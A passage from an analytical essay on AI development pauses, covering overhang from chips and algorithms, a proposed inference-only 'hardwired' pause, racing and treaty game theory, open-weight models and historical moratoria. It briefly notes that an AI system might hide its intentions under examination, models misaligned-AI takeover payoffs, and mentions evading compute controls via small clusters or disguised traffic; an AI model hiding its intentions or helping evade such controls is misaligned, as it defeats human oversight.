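Some critics say that a pause would harm these people rather than merely fail to help them. One argues that a government that forcibly stops companies from developing cures harms patients, just as someone would by holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. Whether the missing cure is called a harm or a forgone benefit makes no difference to a patient who dies of cancer.

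Supporters of regulation reply that the disease killed the patient. A scientist who retires a year before she would have discovered a cure hasn't harmed anyone, and patients have no right to research that nobody has done. The critic answers that retiring is a choice not to help, whereas a ban stops people who are willing to help. But force can't be the whole explanation, because a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without coercing anyone. The patient had a claim to the surgeon's care.

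The critic is right that a ban is more than a failure to help. But, like Bostrom's surgery analogy, the critic's comparison leaves out people who never agreed to the risk. A closer comparison is a regulator that keeps a new drug off the market until trials show it is safe. Some patients die waiting, and a good regulator should count those deaths as a reason against delay, but most people wouldn't say the regulator killed them.

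If causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them, developers have more reason to be careful about launching a dangerous system, since a launch that went wrong would kill people who would otherwise have lived. If the two are equally bad, both sides have to compare the number of deaths they expect from delay and from going ahead.

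## Would a pause store up a faster jump later?

According to the overhang argument, chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so the first training run afterward could skip levels of capability that developers would otherwise have reached one at a time. Nobody would have studied the intermediate models or found their faults in use, and governments would have less warning.

### Chips, algorithms and small clusters

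The best-known version of this worry is about hardware. Gan cites an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If that continued during a pause, developers would restart with four times as much computing power after one year and about 1,000 times as much after five.

Algorithmic improvements can also accumulate during a pause. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett who defends AI successors) reports estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If computing power also grew fourfold, a year of such progress would make the first training run after a pause equivalent to one 12 to 240 times as large.

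Developers gain the same multiples in a year without a pause, so these figures are less alarming than they sound. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last, so four times as much may yield only a step or two. The six-month doubling is also partly due to companies spending more on each new model. If a pause made investors less willing to buy chips, and computing power doubled only once a year, developers would have twice as much after a one-year pause instead of four times as much.

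Better algorithms can also undermine a pause while it is in force, by letting people train dangerous models on modest equipment. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use, the computing power needed for a given training run falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. At the sixtyfold rate, that would take less than 14 months. In the extreme case Peter Barnett describes, one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a dangerous model, and controls on chips would probably be useless. Long before that, developers might spread a run across many small clusters that are each legal. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would create, though a skilled group might disguise that traffic.

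*Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post introducing the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that any pause policy may have a breakdown point, where training runs become too small for governments to police. That point gets closer as the number of chips grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies this to a plan by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. A secret programme that began late in the pause would have more computing power than one that began early, so it would take less time to reach the paused frontier. If the world's computing power kept doubling every six months, a thousandth of the 2040 total would roughly equal the entire 2035 total.

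What accumulates depends on the kind of pause.

| Kind of pause | Chips that can train frontier models | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| One company delays its next model | Keep accumulating | Keep improving, because smaller experiments continue |
| Companies must use all their computing power to serve customers | Keep accumulating | Improve more slowly, because companies can't run experiments |
| Governments ban only large training runs | Keep accumulating | Keep improving through smaller runs |
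| Governments adopt the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Accumulate only if governments don't cap production | Largely stop improving if the research ban works |
| Governments adopt the "hardwired" pause described below | Decline as governments retire old stock | Keep improving unless governments also restrict research |

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* presents the option in the second row as a stopgap. Customers would keep paying for AI services during such a pause, so companies would have the money and a reason to buy more chips.

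Governments can switch off surplus chips or limit their use after the restart, but they can't make researchers forget a better algorithm. Peter Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt would also have to cover training data, so that progress in one input doesn't offset limits on another.

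### How much of a one-year pause survives

Gan's model of AI development gives a rough idea of how much delay remains after the catch-up. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, so quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed. At full speed, development takes 18 months. If a company stops for *d* months, starting in month *z*, and then resumes with the same share of its larger computing power, it finishes in month *t*, where:

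2^(t/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(z/12) × (2^(d/12) − 1)

With a one-year pause at the start, the company reaches the final system when *t* is about 23 months. It does 18 months of development in about 11, so the 12-month pause delays the system by only about five months. Without a pause, the company takes 2.9 months to cross the upper half of the capability range, where most of the danger lies. With the pause, it takes about 2.1, so regulators would lose more than a quarter of a period that was already too short for most legislatures to pass a law.

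A regulator could prevent the catch-up by limiting the share of computing power that goes to capability research after the pause, as in Gan's plan to learn first and develop later. But the limit would apply just when companies were most eager to use all their computing power.

### When catching up lowers the risk

Gan also finds that the catch-up can make people safer, even if safety research during the pause achieves nothing. In this version of the model, a one-year pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 70 per cent.

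The pause lowers the total hazard because it moves time from dangerous levels of capability to a fairly safe one. Waiting with the first model adds 0.028. The company then has more computing power, so it passes through the later levels faster, and people spend less time living with each of the more dangerous models, which removes 0.201. The hazard from the advances themselves doesn't change, because the company makes the same advances. If computing power didn't grow, the company wouldn't catch up, and the pause would only add hazard.

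The later a pause starts, the more dangerous the model people live with during it. A one-year pause adds as much hazard as it removes if it starts in month 12.8, so starting earlier lowers the risk and starting later raises it.

This assumes that the monthly danger of advancing is proportional to speed, so the total danger from the advances is the same at any pace. If the monthly danger rose with the square of speed instead, the same one-year pause at the start would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 78 per cent. Nobody has measured how danger varies with speed, but a more than proportional rise is plausible.

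Even if danger is proportional to speed, the result is a weak argument for pausing. The benefit comes from having more chips during the dangerous period, so giving developers more chips without a pause would also help. The calculation also assumes that researchers learn nothing at any stage. If they learn most from systems close to the dangerous ones, as Bostrom and Amodei expect, they would lose their best opportunity to learn by rushing through those levels.

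*AI Breakout Time*, a forum post, gives a different reason for pausing early. Existing models already speed up the development of their successors, so a pause that starts at a higher level of capability leaves less of the time-consuming work for a rogue developer to do. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the first half of the capability range takes 15 months and the second half takes three.

### A pause built into the chips

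In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities proposed a way to pause without building up a hardware overhang. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which can run approved models but can't practically train new ones. Once there were enough of the new chips, governments would phase out the old ones. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised the plan in an essay published in English by Mint and in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*. They claim the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

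Training repeatedly changes a model's weights, while inference only uses them. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the philosopher Wesley Holliday explains that the new chips would restrict operations that training needs. The most extreme design would etch the weights of one approved model into the chip. Taalas, a chip company, has already done this with Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports the company's claim that its chip generates text 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, though nobody had published independent tests.

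Nobody can correct or replace a model on such a chip without making a new chip, according to ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*. This has made the design unattractive while companies release better models every few months, and a pause would remove much of that disadvantage. But if someone found a dangerous flaw in an approved model after factories had made a million copies, governments would have to accept the flaw or scrap the chips.

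More flexible chips are harder to separate from training hardware. According to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*, reading a long prompt takes a lot of parallel arithmetic, and several new inference systems use general-purpose graphics chips (GPUs) for this. Those GPUs are also the usual hardware for training. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips can train frontier models too, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so a ban that covered only Nvidia's products would leave a large gap.

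### Why the supply chain helps

The strongest part of the plan is control over new chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). William Fithian, a statistician and co-author of the proposal, says China can build the second-best type of printing machine but still needs parts from abroad.

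It may be better to control high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging than the printing machines, which also make chips for other uses. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest AI chip designers used about 90 per cent of the world's capacity for such memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic production. Restricting these two inputs would therefore affect few other industries. The Taalas chip needs neither, so governments could in principle cut off both for training chips while letting factories make chips like it.

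The existing stock of chips is harder to control. Governments would have to find and register nearly all of them, then check for years that nobody was using them for training. Fithian argues that expensive chips leave long paper trails in sales and tax records, and that cheating on a useful scale would be easy to notice. By his estimate, training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. He accepts that the verification tools are still being developed.

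Eichengreen and colleagues also acknowledge that countries might not sustain the pause without a thorough census of chips, and that companies with approved models could become monopolies unless governments regulated them. Their proposal would let international research centres keep some chips capable of training AI for declared, transparent work.

Supporters of an agreement think the history of nuclear weapons makes one worth trying. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues the opposite, because four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Four countries in more than half a century would be a good record for a plan meant to last ten years. But an AI agreement may have less room for failure, because a single secret superintelligence might end the world, which no additional nuclear state has done.

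### Could it last ten years?

The ten-year claim depends mostly on algorithms. The table starts with Fithian's figure of 100,000 chips and shows how many of the same chips a developer would need later for a run of the same length.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Chips to match Astra after 5 years | Chips to match Astra after 10 years | Chips after 10 years for a model that would need 100 times Astra's computing power today |
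|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 13,000 | 1,700 | 170,000 |
| 2 times | 3,100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 3 times | 410 | 2 | 170 |
| 60 times | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

Astra already exists, so the last column matters most. If algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, someone violating the pause would still need a huge data centre after a decade. If it tripled each year, which is the low end of the historical estimates Peter Barnett cites, 170 chips would be enough. Scher and colleagues already consider clusters of fewer than 100 chips quite difficult to find. A hardwired pause could therefore last ten years only if algorithmic progress became much slower than it has been.

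A pause might store up a faster jump, since few researchers could test their ideas in large training runs. The plan would also give the world a growing supply of chips for running AI, and AI can do research. Holliday says inference-only chips would prevent recursive self-improvement through the training of new models. But they wouldn't stop an approved model from inventing better training methods that someone could use later or try on a hidden cluster. Peter Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could rapidly improve algorithms through inference alone. Regulators could refuse to approve models that are good at such research, but many of the same abilities make a model useful for ordinary programming and science.

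The plan works best at preventing a sudden jump if algorithms improve slowly. Few chips suitable for training would remain at the end of the pause, so developers would have to wait for factories to make more, and governments could limit how many the factories made each year. But if algorithmic efficiency had tripled every year, the chips left in the research centres might be enough for a sudden jump.

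## Who gains ground during a pause?

Anyone not bound by a pause gains time to catch up, and the pause may also protect whoever was already ahead. The likely beneficiaries are leading companies, rival states and developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If a less careful developer takes the lead, extinction becomes more likely. If a careful company or government uses the pause to entrench itself, humanity may survive but still lose most of its potential.

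Suppose a careful developer would have a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and a careless one 30 per cent. If a pause raised the careless developer's chance of finishing first from 20 to 40 per cent, it would add four percentage points of extinction risk. Safety research during the pause would have to remove more than that for the pause to reduce the risk overall. The winner's politics don't affect this calculation, because a dictatorship that builds superintelligence safely hasn't caused a catastrophe if catastrophe means only extinction. Fear of a rival's values is therefore a reason against pausing only if catastrophe includes lost potential.

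### Leading companies

Pretraining is the most expensive stage of building a model, according to UA.News. An industry-wide pause would let the leading companies postpone that expense while customers kept paying for existing models, and no competitor could overtake them with a better one. Safety rules could also keep newcomers out, since a large company can afford risk reports and outside testers more easily than a start-up can.

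A ceiling on capability helps companies just below it, because they can keep training until they reach the leaders' level. Customers could then choose among several similar models, and the leaders would have to compete on price. Leaders therefore gain most from a pause that holds every company at its current level.

A lab that pauses alone loses ground. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs competing for a commercial prize, in which a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. In the model, a lab level with two rivals has a 33 per cent chance of winning, which falls to 31 per cent if it finishes six weeks late and to 17 per cent if it finishes a year late. These figures are only illustrative, because Gan set the value of a head start to make the labs race at an assumed speed.

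### The charge of regulatory capture

In 2025 and again in August 2026, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, he claims that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it could easily meet, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-source models.

The timing of Anthropic's proposals has added to the suspicion. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that the company suggested a slowdown in June, days after filing confidentially to go public. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. UA.News, citing Semafor, reports that one of the company's top lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. Anthropic raised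 $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei published his outline for legislation, which would let states impose stricter rules.

The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees with the critics. In UA.News's summary, he argues that real capture happens over years and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and are largely wary of the industry. That is a fair point about a law's broad aims, but companies can still influence the details in private, as the leaked bill suggests. The content of the rules is better evidence than how publicly they are debated. Amodei's proposed rules would bind only frontier companies and would slow Anthropic itself, which fits poorly with a plan to crush start-ups. They could still protect the leaders from a well-funded newcomer about to reach the frontier.

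A company can also want common rules for honest reasons. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Each might prefer a slower race but fear losing if it slows down alone. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even when they expect success to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms may back regulation because shared limits would ease the pressure on them to neglect safety. A request for regulation is therefore weak evidence of a firm's motive, since firms seeking regulatory capture and firms trapped in a race would both make it.

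### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

In Gan's model, three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they chose one pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 per cent. If only one lab adopted the slower pace, its rivals would cut the share of computing power they give to capability research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57 per cent.

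Each racing lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, while a head start improves its odds of winning the prize. With *N* labs, it accepts another month's delay only if the delay would reduce the industry's total hazard by at least:

N*r* + κ(N − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, this comes to 0.083 for racing labs. Labs deciding together would accept the delay for a reduction of *r*, or 0.0025. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the figure for racing labs falls to about 0.017, still nearly seven times the figure for labs deciding together.

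The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it leaves the incentive to race unchanged.

Antitrust law makes a private agreement risky, because rivals that jointly withhold better products look like a cartel. Gan notes that US Department of Justice guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, weighing harm to competition against the benefits. Shared safety tests should be easier to defend than a shared release date, and much easier than an agreement on prices. But lawyers have warned that even the regular standards meetings planned under the accord may raise antitrust concerns. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety research as one way to avoid a race to the bottom. That would help with safety but wouldn't settle how fast companies should build.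 A law limiting speed would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since companies wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other.

Having fewer companies also weakens the race. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that adding firms increases both speed and risk, and that consolidation can help in some circumstances. If catastrophe means extinction, these results favour mergers. If it means lost potential, a merger is worthwhile only if the gain in safety outweighs the danger that the surviving company gains lasting control over everyone else.

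### How long the United States could stop

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about 12 months to catch up if American developers stopped. Scher and colleagues expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up in about six months, though both estimates are judgments rather than measurements.

Catching up can take longer than the lead itself because followers learn from the leader. They read its papers, study its products and sometimes steal its methods, and when the leader stops, they have less and less left to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a formula for this. If *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research when the leader stops, then:

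catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

If the follower copies nothing, a six-month lead lasts six months into a pause. If half of the follower's progress comes from copying, the lead lasts about eight months, and if four-fifths does, about 12. The disagreement over whether the lead would last six or 12 months could therefore be about how much Chinese companies depend on American work.

The leader can also try to extend its lead. In a fuller version of the model, better security that halved the rate of copying would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. Chip restrictions that cut the follower's own research speed by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5 months.

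Falling behind may also make a developer less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players repeatedly chose between a safe step forward and an unsafe one that was 50% longer and earned more immediately. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize but risked a setback. Falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. A country that lost its lead during a pause might likewise be less careful about safety afterwards, although the setback in the experiment affected only one player, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt both sides.

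### Would both countries prefer to pause?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it, only if the risk of losing control is low. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Suppose a country's payoff is 10 if it wins the race with an aligned AI, −10 if the other side wins with an aligned AI, and −90 if a misaligned AI takes over. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The table gives one country's average payoff.

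| What the country does | Risk of takeover | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 5% | 0 | −14 |
| Races | 5% | 5 | −4.5 |
| Pauses | 20% | 0 | −26 |
| Races | 20% | −10 | −18 |

At a 5 per cent risk, racing is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, the country should race only if its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them help. An agreement to pause then needs no punishment for cheats, but each side needs assurance that the other will comply. With these numbers, a country should pause if it is more than 44 per cent confident that its rival will. If losing were twice as bad as winning is good, that threshold would be 55 per cent.

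The game changes when the risk of a takeover passes *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the loss from a takeover. Here that threshold is 10 per cent. A leader who compares military dominance with the death of every citizen might set it lower. But a commenter on the essay notes that winning could mean using the reachable universe's resources for one's own values, which might make *W* as large as *D* and raise the threshold to 50 per cent. Concern for humanity's potential can therefore make a government more willing to race, if it believes that only its own side would use that potential well. The commenter doubts this belief and expects that most humans in charge of superintelligence would produce very good futures in the long run.

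Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time, and think it might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, a safety threshold rises steadily, and both firms face a shared danger whenever the more advanced one is above it. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome depends on the effective hazard of racing, λ:

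- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both limits. But pacing also requires that safety isn't too far behind, because otherwise the leader would have to wait so long that it would prefer to keep racing despite the danger.

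Secrecy makes restraint harder because if companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing can then last only if the rival notices soon enough. This supports letting outside evaluators see unreleased models. Nobody knows which of the three ranges the real industry is in.

### What would hold a treaty together

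*Agreements Have a Clock* uses a prisoner's dilemma, so its treaty needs inspections to deter cheating. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 if both race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once there is about a 32 per cent chance that the other country will catch it in time and resume development. At that chance of detection, a country that weighs these payoffs would be deterred, but one that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time.

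As chips accumulate during a pause, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two, although neither country has openly advanced. This leaves less time to respond, so inspectors have to find violations faster. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months. If the treaty also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, it lasts about 25 months. The payoffs and costs are invented, so the dates aren't forecasts. The more reliable conclusion is that a treaty should tighten its inspections over time or limit the growth in chips.

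China would also have to accept second place. In the example, each country gets half the control if they return to racing. If the leader could expect 60 per cent instead, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement would last less than three months. American chip controls might lengthen the US lead and so make a treaty less attractive to China.

The two governments' public positions are far from an agreement to pause. Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) reports that Vice President Vance, asked about pausing dangerous AI development, said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Xi Jinping has mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI, but it is hard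 to tell how much weight he gives it. Vance's answer is what one would expect in a stag hunt. If he meant it, reliable verification could change the American position, but Trump might still object even with proof that China had stopped.

### Open-weight models

A pause that applies only to frontier models also lets open models catch up. Suppose the best open model is six months behind the best closed one. The formula for the catch-up time can also be used to calculate what share of this gap would remain during a pause.

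| Length of pause | No copying | Copying supplies half of progress | Copying supplies four-fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 75% | 76% | 77% |
| 3 months | 50% | 56% | 59% |
| 6 months | None | 21% | 31% |
| 12 months | None | None | Almost none |

If every leading company stopped completely, a delay of about six weeks, like Anthropic's, would close roughly a quarter of a six-month gap. A three-month gap would close in half the time a six-month gap would take.

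The pause wouldn't bring powerful open models any sooner. Open developers who kept pace would reach today's frontier in six months without it, and would take at least as long with it because they would have less to copy. But once they caught up, companies and governments would no longer have better models than criminals, an advantage they might need to find software flaws first or to detect an engineered pathogen. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Scher and colleagues note that if a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models.

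Under the extinction definition, this spread is mostly a danger, since more people could misuse the models and remove their safeguards. Under the forgone-potential definition, it also has a benefit, because widely available models make it harder for one company or state to gain permanent control. Gan identifies another possible benefit, which is that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

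### One company, one country or two

When a single company pauses, its domestic rivals gain first. A national rule prevents that, but foreign developers gain instead. The pace Gan's three labs would jointly choose is so slow that a foreign follower would overtake them in about 14 months. Rules that reduce risk at home can also raise it worldwide. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, when a rival country is racing, a monthly risk ceiling raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, and a long lag on the models used for research raises it to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader near the end, so the follower reaches dangerous levels too.

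Halting completely for a year while safety research continues does much better, though the result depends on when the danger ends. In these calculations, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

| Policy | Who gains ground | Chance of catastrophe if the danger ends when one country finishes | Chance if it lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | Neither gains from a pause | 80% | 99% |
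| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | The follower, which draws level | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | Neither gains on the other | 7% | 79% |

If both countries paused for only 12 months, the chance in the third column would be 27 per cent, hardly better than if the leader paused alone. The main advantage of a treaty is that the leader can pause for longer without giving up its lead. The last column is much worse because the less careful country still builds its own superintelligence. The United States could reduce that danger by sharing its safety research, even without a treaty.

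A treaty also strengthens the governments that run it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, other countries would have to stop AI development at a level that the United States and China set. If those two governments never gave up that power and humanity survived, the outcome would not be a catastrophe under the extinction definition, but it might be one under the lost-potential definition, depending on how they used the power.

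## Do temporary technology pauses become permanent?

Under the draft treaty, either the United States or China could prolong the halt on its own, so a pause meant to be temporary might never end. Matthew Barnett, who defends AI successors, raised this worry in 2023. He put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 per cent, defining such a pause as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Restrictions that ended after 15 years would count, so his figure doesn't estimate the risk of a permanent pause. Barnett didn't find it particularly plausible that humanity would never build advanced AI, but he thought the possibility worth considering.

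### How a pause could outlast its purpose

Governments might extend a short halt. Barnett's example is Germany, where Angela Merkel's government shut the oldest nuclear plants for three months after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Those plants never reopened, and the last German reactors closed in 2023. The example is weaker than it looks, because many German voters and parties already wanted to end nuclear power. An earlier government had passed a law to phase it out, and Merkel had postponed the closures only a few months before the accident.

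Regulation can also stop a technology without a ban. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to supply 56 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, according to *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay by Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts. Nuclear plants have supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. Companies could still apply to build them, but regulators kept adding requirements. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold rise in the cost of building American nuclear plants to safety oversight, though high interest rates and slower growth in demand also hurt the industry.

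A pause can become permanent if nobody can meet the condition for ending it. If governments require proof that an AI system is safe, Barnett doubts that companies could provide it even within decades, because the system might hide its intentions even under close examination. A pause can also block the research needed to end it. Opponents of geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by reflecting sunlight) object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but AI Impacts points out that the evidence is missing because opponents have stopped even small experiments.

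Officials have their own reasons to prolong a pause. People will blame a regulator for approving a system that causes a disaster, but hardly anyone will blame it for refusing one that would have been safe. An agency set up to enforce a pause also has staff and a budget that depend on the pause continuing. And the longer the pause lasts, the more officials may fear a sudden jump in capability when it ends.

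Public opinion could also keep a pause in place. Bostrom imagines a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban", and warns that campaigning for a pause could polarise people so much that institutions can no longer adjust the policy. Barnett adds that people who fear for their jobs or dislike change might come to support the pause, and solving alignment would give them no reason to end it.

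Bostrom suggests that a pause could continue indefinitely even if everyone wanted it to end eventually, because people often care far more about today than about later. He compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. Suppose launching superintelligence brings immediate dangers worth −10 and later benefits worth 15, and people give half weight to anything that doesn't happen today. Launching today is then worth −10 + 7.5, or −2.5. Launching next year is worth half of (−10 + 15), or 2.5. So people plan to launch next year, but when next year comes, they make the same calculation and postpone again.

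A temporary pause can become permanent even if each decision-maker's preferences are consistent. Suppose the officials in charge are always healthy people of about 45 who would like to wait 25 years, until they are old enough to need the medical benefits of AI. By then a new group of 45-year-olds will be in charge, and they will want another 25 years. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

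### Eight pauses

The table covers eight restrictions on technologies or industries. Officials or scientists presented most of them as temporary or conditional. The American ban on supersonic flight over land had no end condition, but it is included because it shows what can lead a government to reconsider an old rule.

| Restriction | Stated end condition | Who could lift it | Commercial pressure to end it | Duration | Result |
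|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | The scientists themselves, then US funders | Low, but rising | Under 2 years | Ended, with safety rules in its place |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Yearly review during treaty talks | Any of three governments, alone | Little, but strong military pressure | Almost 3 years | Soviet Union resumed testing |
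| US funding for some gain-of-function research, 2014 | A new federal policy for reviewing it | US government | Low | 3 years | Ended, but a broader prohibition followed in 2026 |
| New nuclear plants in California, 1976 | An approved, demonstrated way to dispose of waste permanently | State energy commission or legislature | Weak for most of the period | About 50 years | Condition never met |
| Large-scale fracking in New York, 2008 | Completion of an environmental review | State officials, and since 2020 the legislature | Strong | 6 years as a moratorium | Became a ban |
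| Commercial whaling, agreed in 1982 | Review of whale stocks by 1990 | Three-quarters of voting member countries | Small | About 40 years | Still in force, but some countries hunt outside it |
| Civil supersonic flight over US land, 1973 | None | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or Congress | Weak until recently | 52 years before the order to lift it | President ordered repeal in 2025 |
| Heritable human genome editing, 2015 | Evidence of safety and broad public agreement | Each country separately | Small, but growing | 11 years | Most countries with rules still forbid it |

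The recombinant DNA pause comes closest to what supporters of a short AI pause want. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might spread disease. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February, researchers agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, issued detailed rules in June 1976 and later relaxed them as the hazards proved smaller than scientists had feared.

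The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 with a series that included the largest bomb ever exploded, and the United States followed two weeks later. Barnett counts this moratorium among those that became permanent, because a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground. But the moratorium collapsed before governments agreed on the treaty, and the treaty still allowed them to test underground.

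A pause can end and then return in a stronger form, as happened with US funding for gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more dangerous or more infectious. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to do this to influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it had a policy for reviewing proposals. In 2018 the pause would have seemed to have ended as planned. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered tighter controls, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists a June 2025 notice on terminating or suspending such research.

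In July 2026 the government went further, with a policy that NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the first "explicit prohibition" on dangerous gain-of-function research. It covers any biological agent, not just a list of pathogens. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) reports that research that might fall under the ban can still receive federal money after an enhanced review, but institutions that break the rules could lose eligibility for up to five years. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* adds that officials will also consider restricting privately funded work. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban could make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

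California's law on new nuclear plants shows how a reasonable condition can last for generations. The state can't approve a new plant until its energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to permanently dispose of the most dangerous waste. The federal government has never opened a permanent repository for spent fuel from power plants. In 2022, legislators voted to keep the state's last nuclear plant running longer but kept the restriction on new ones.

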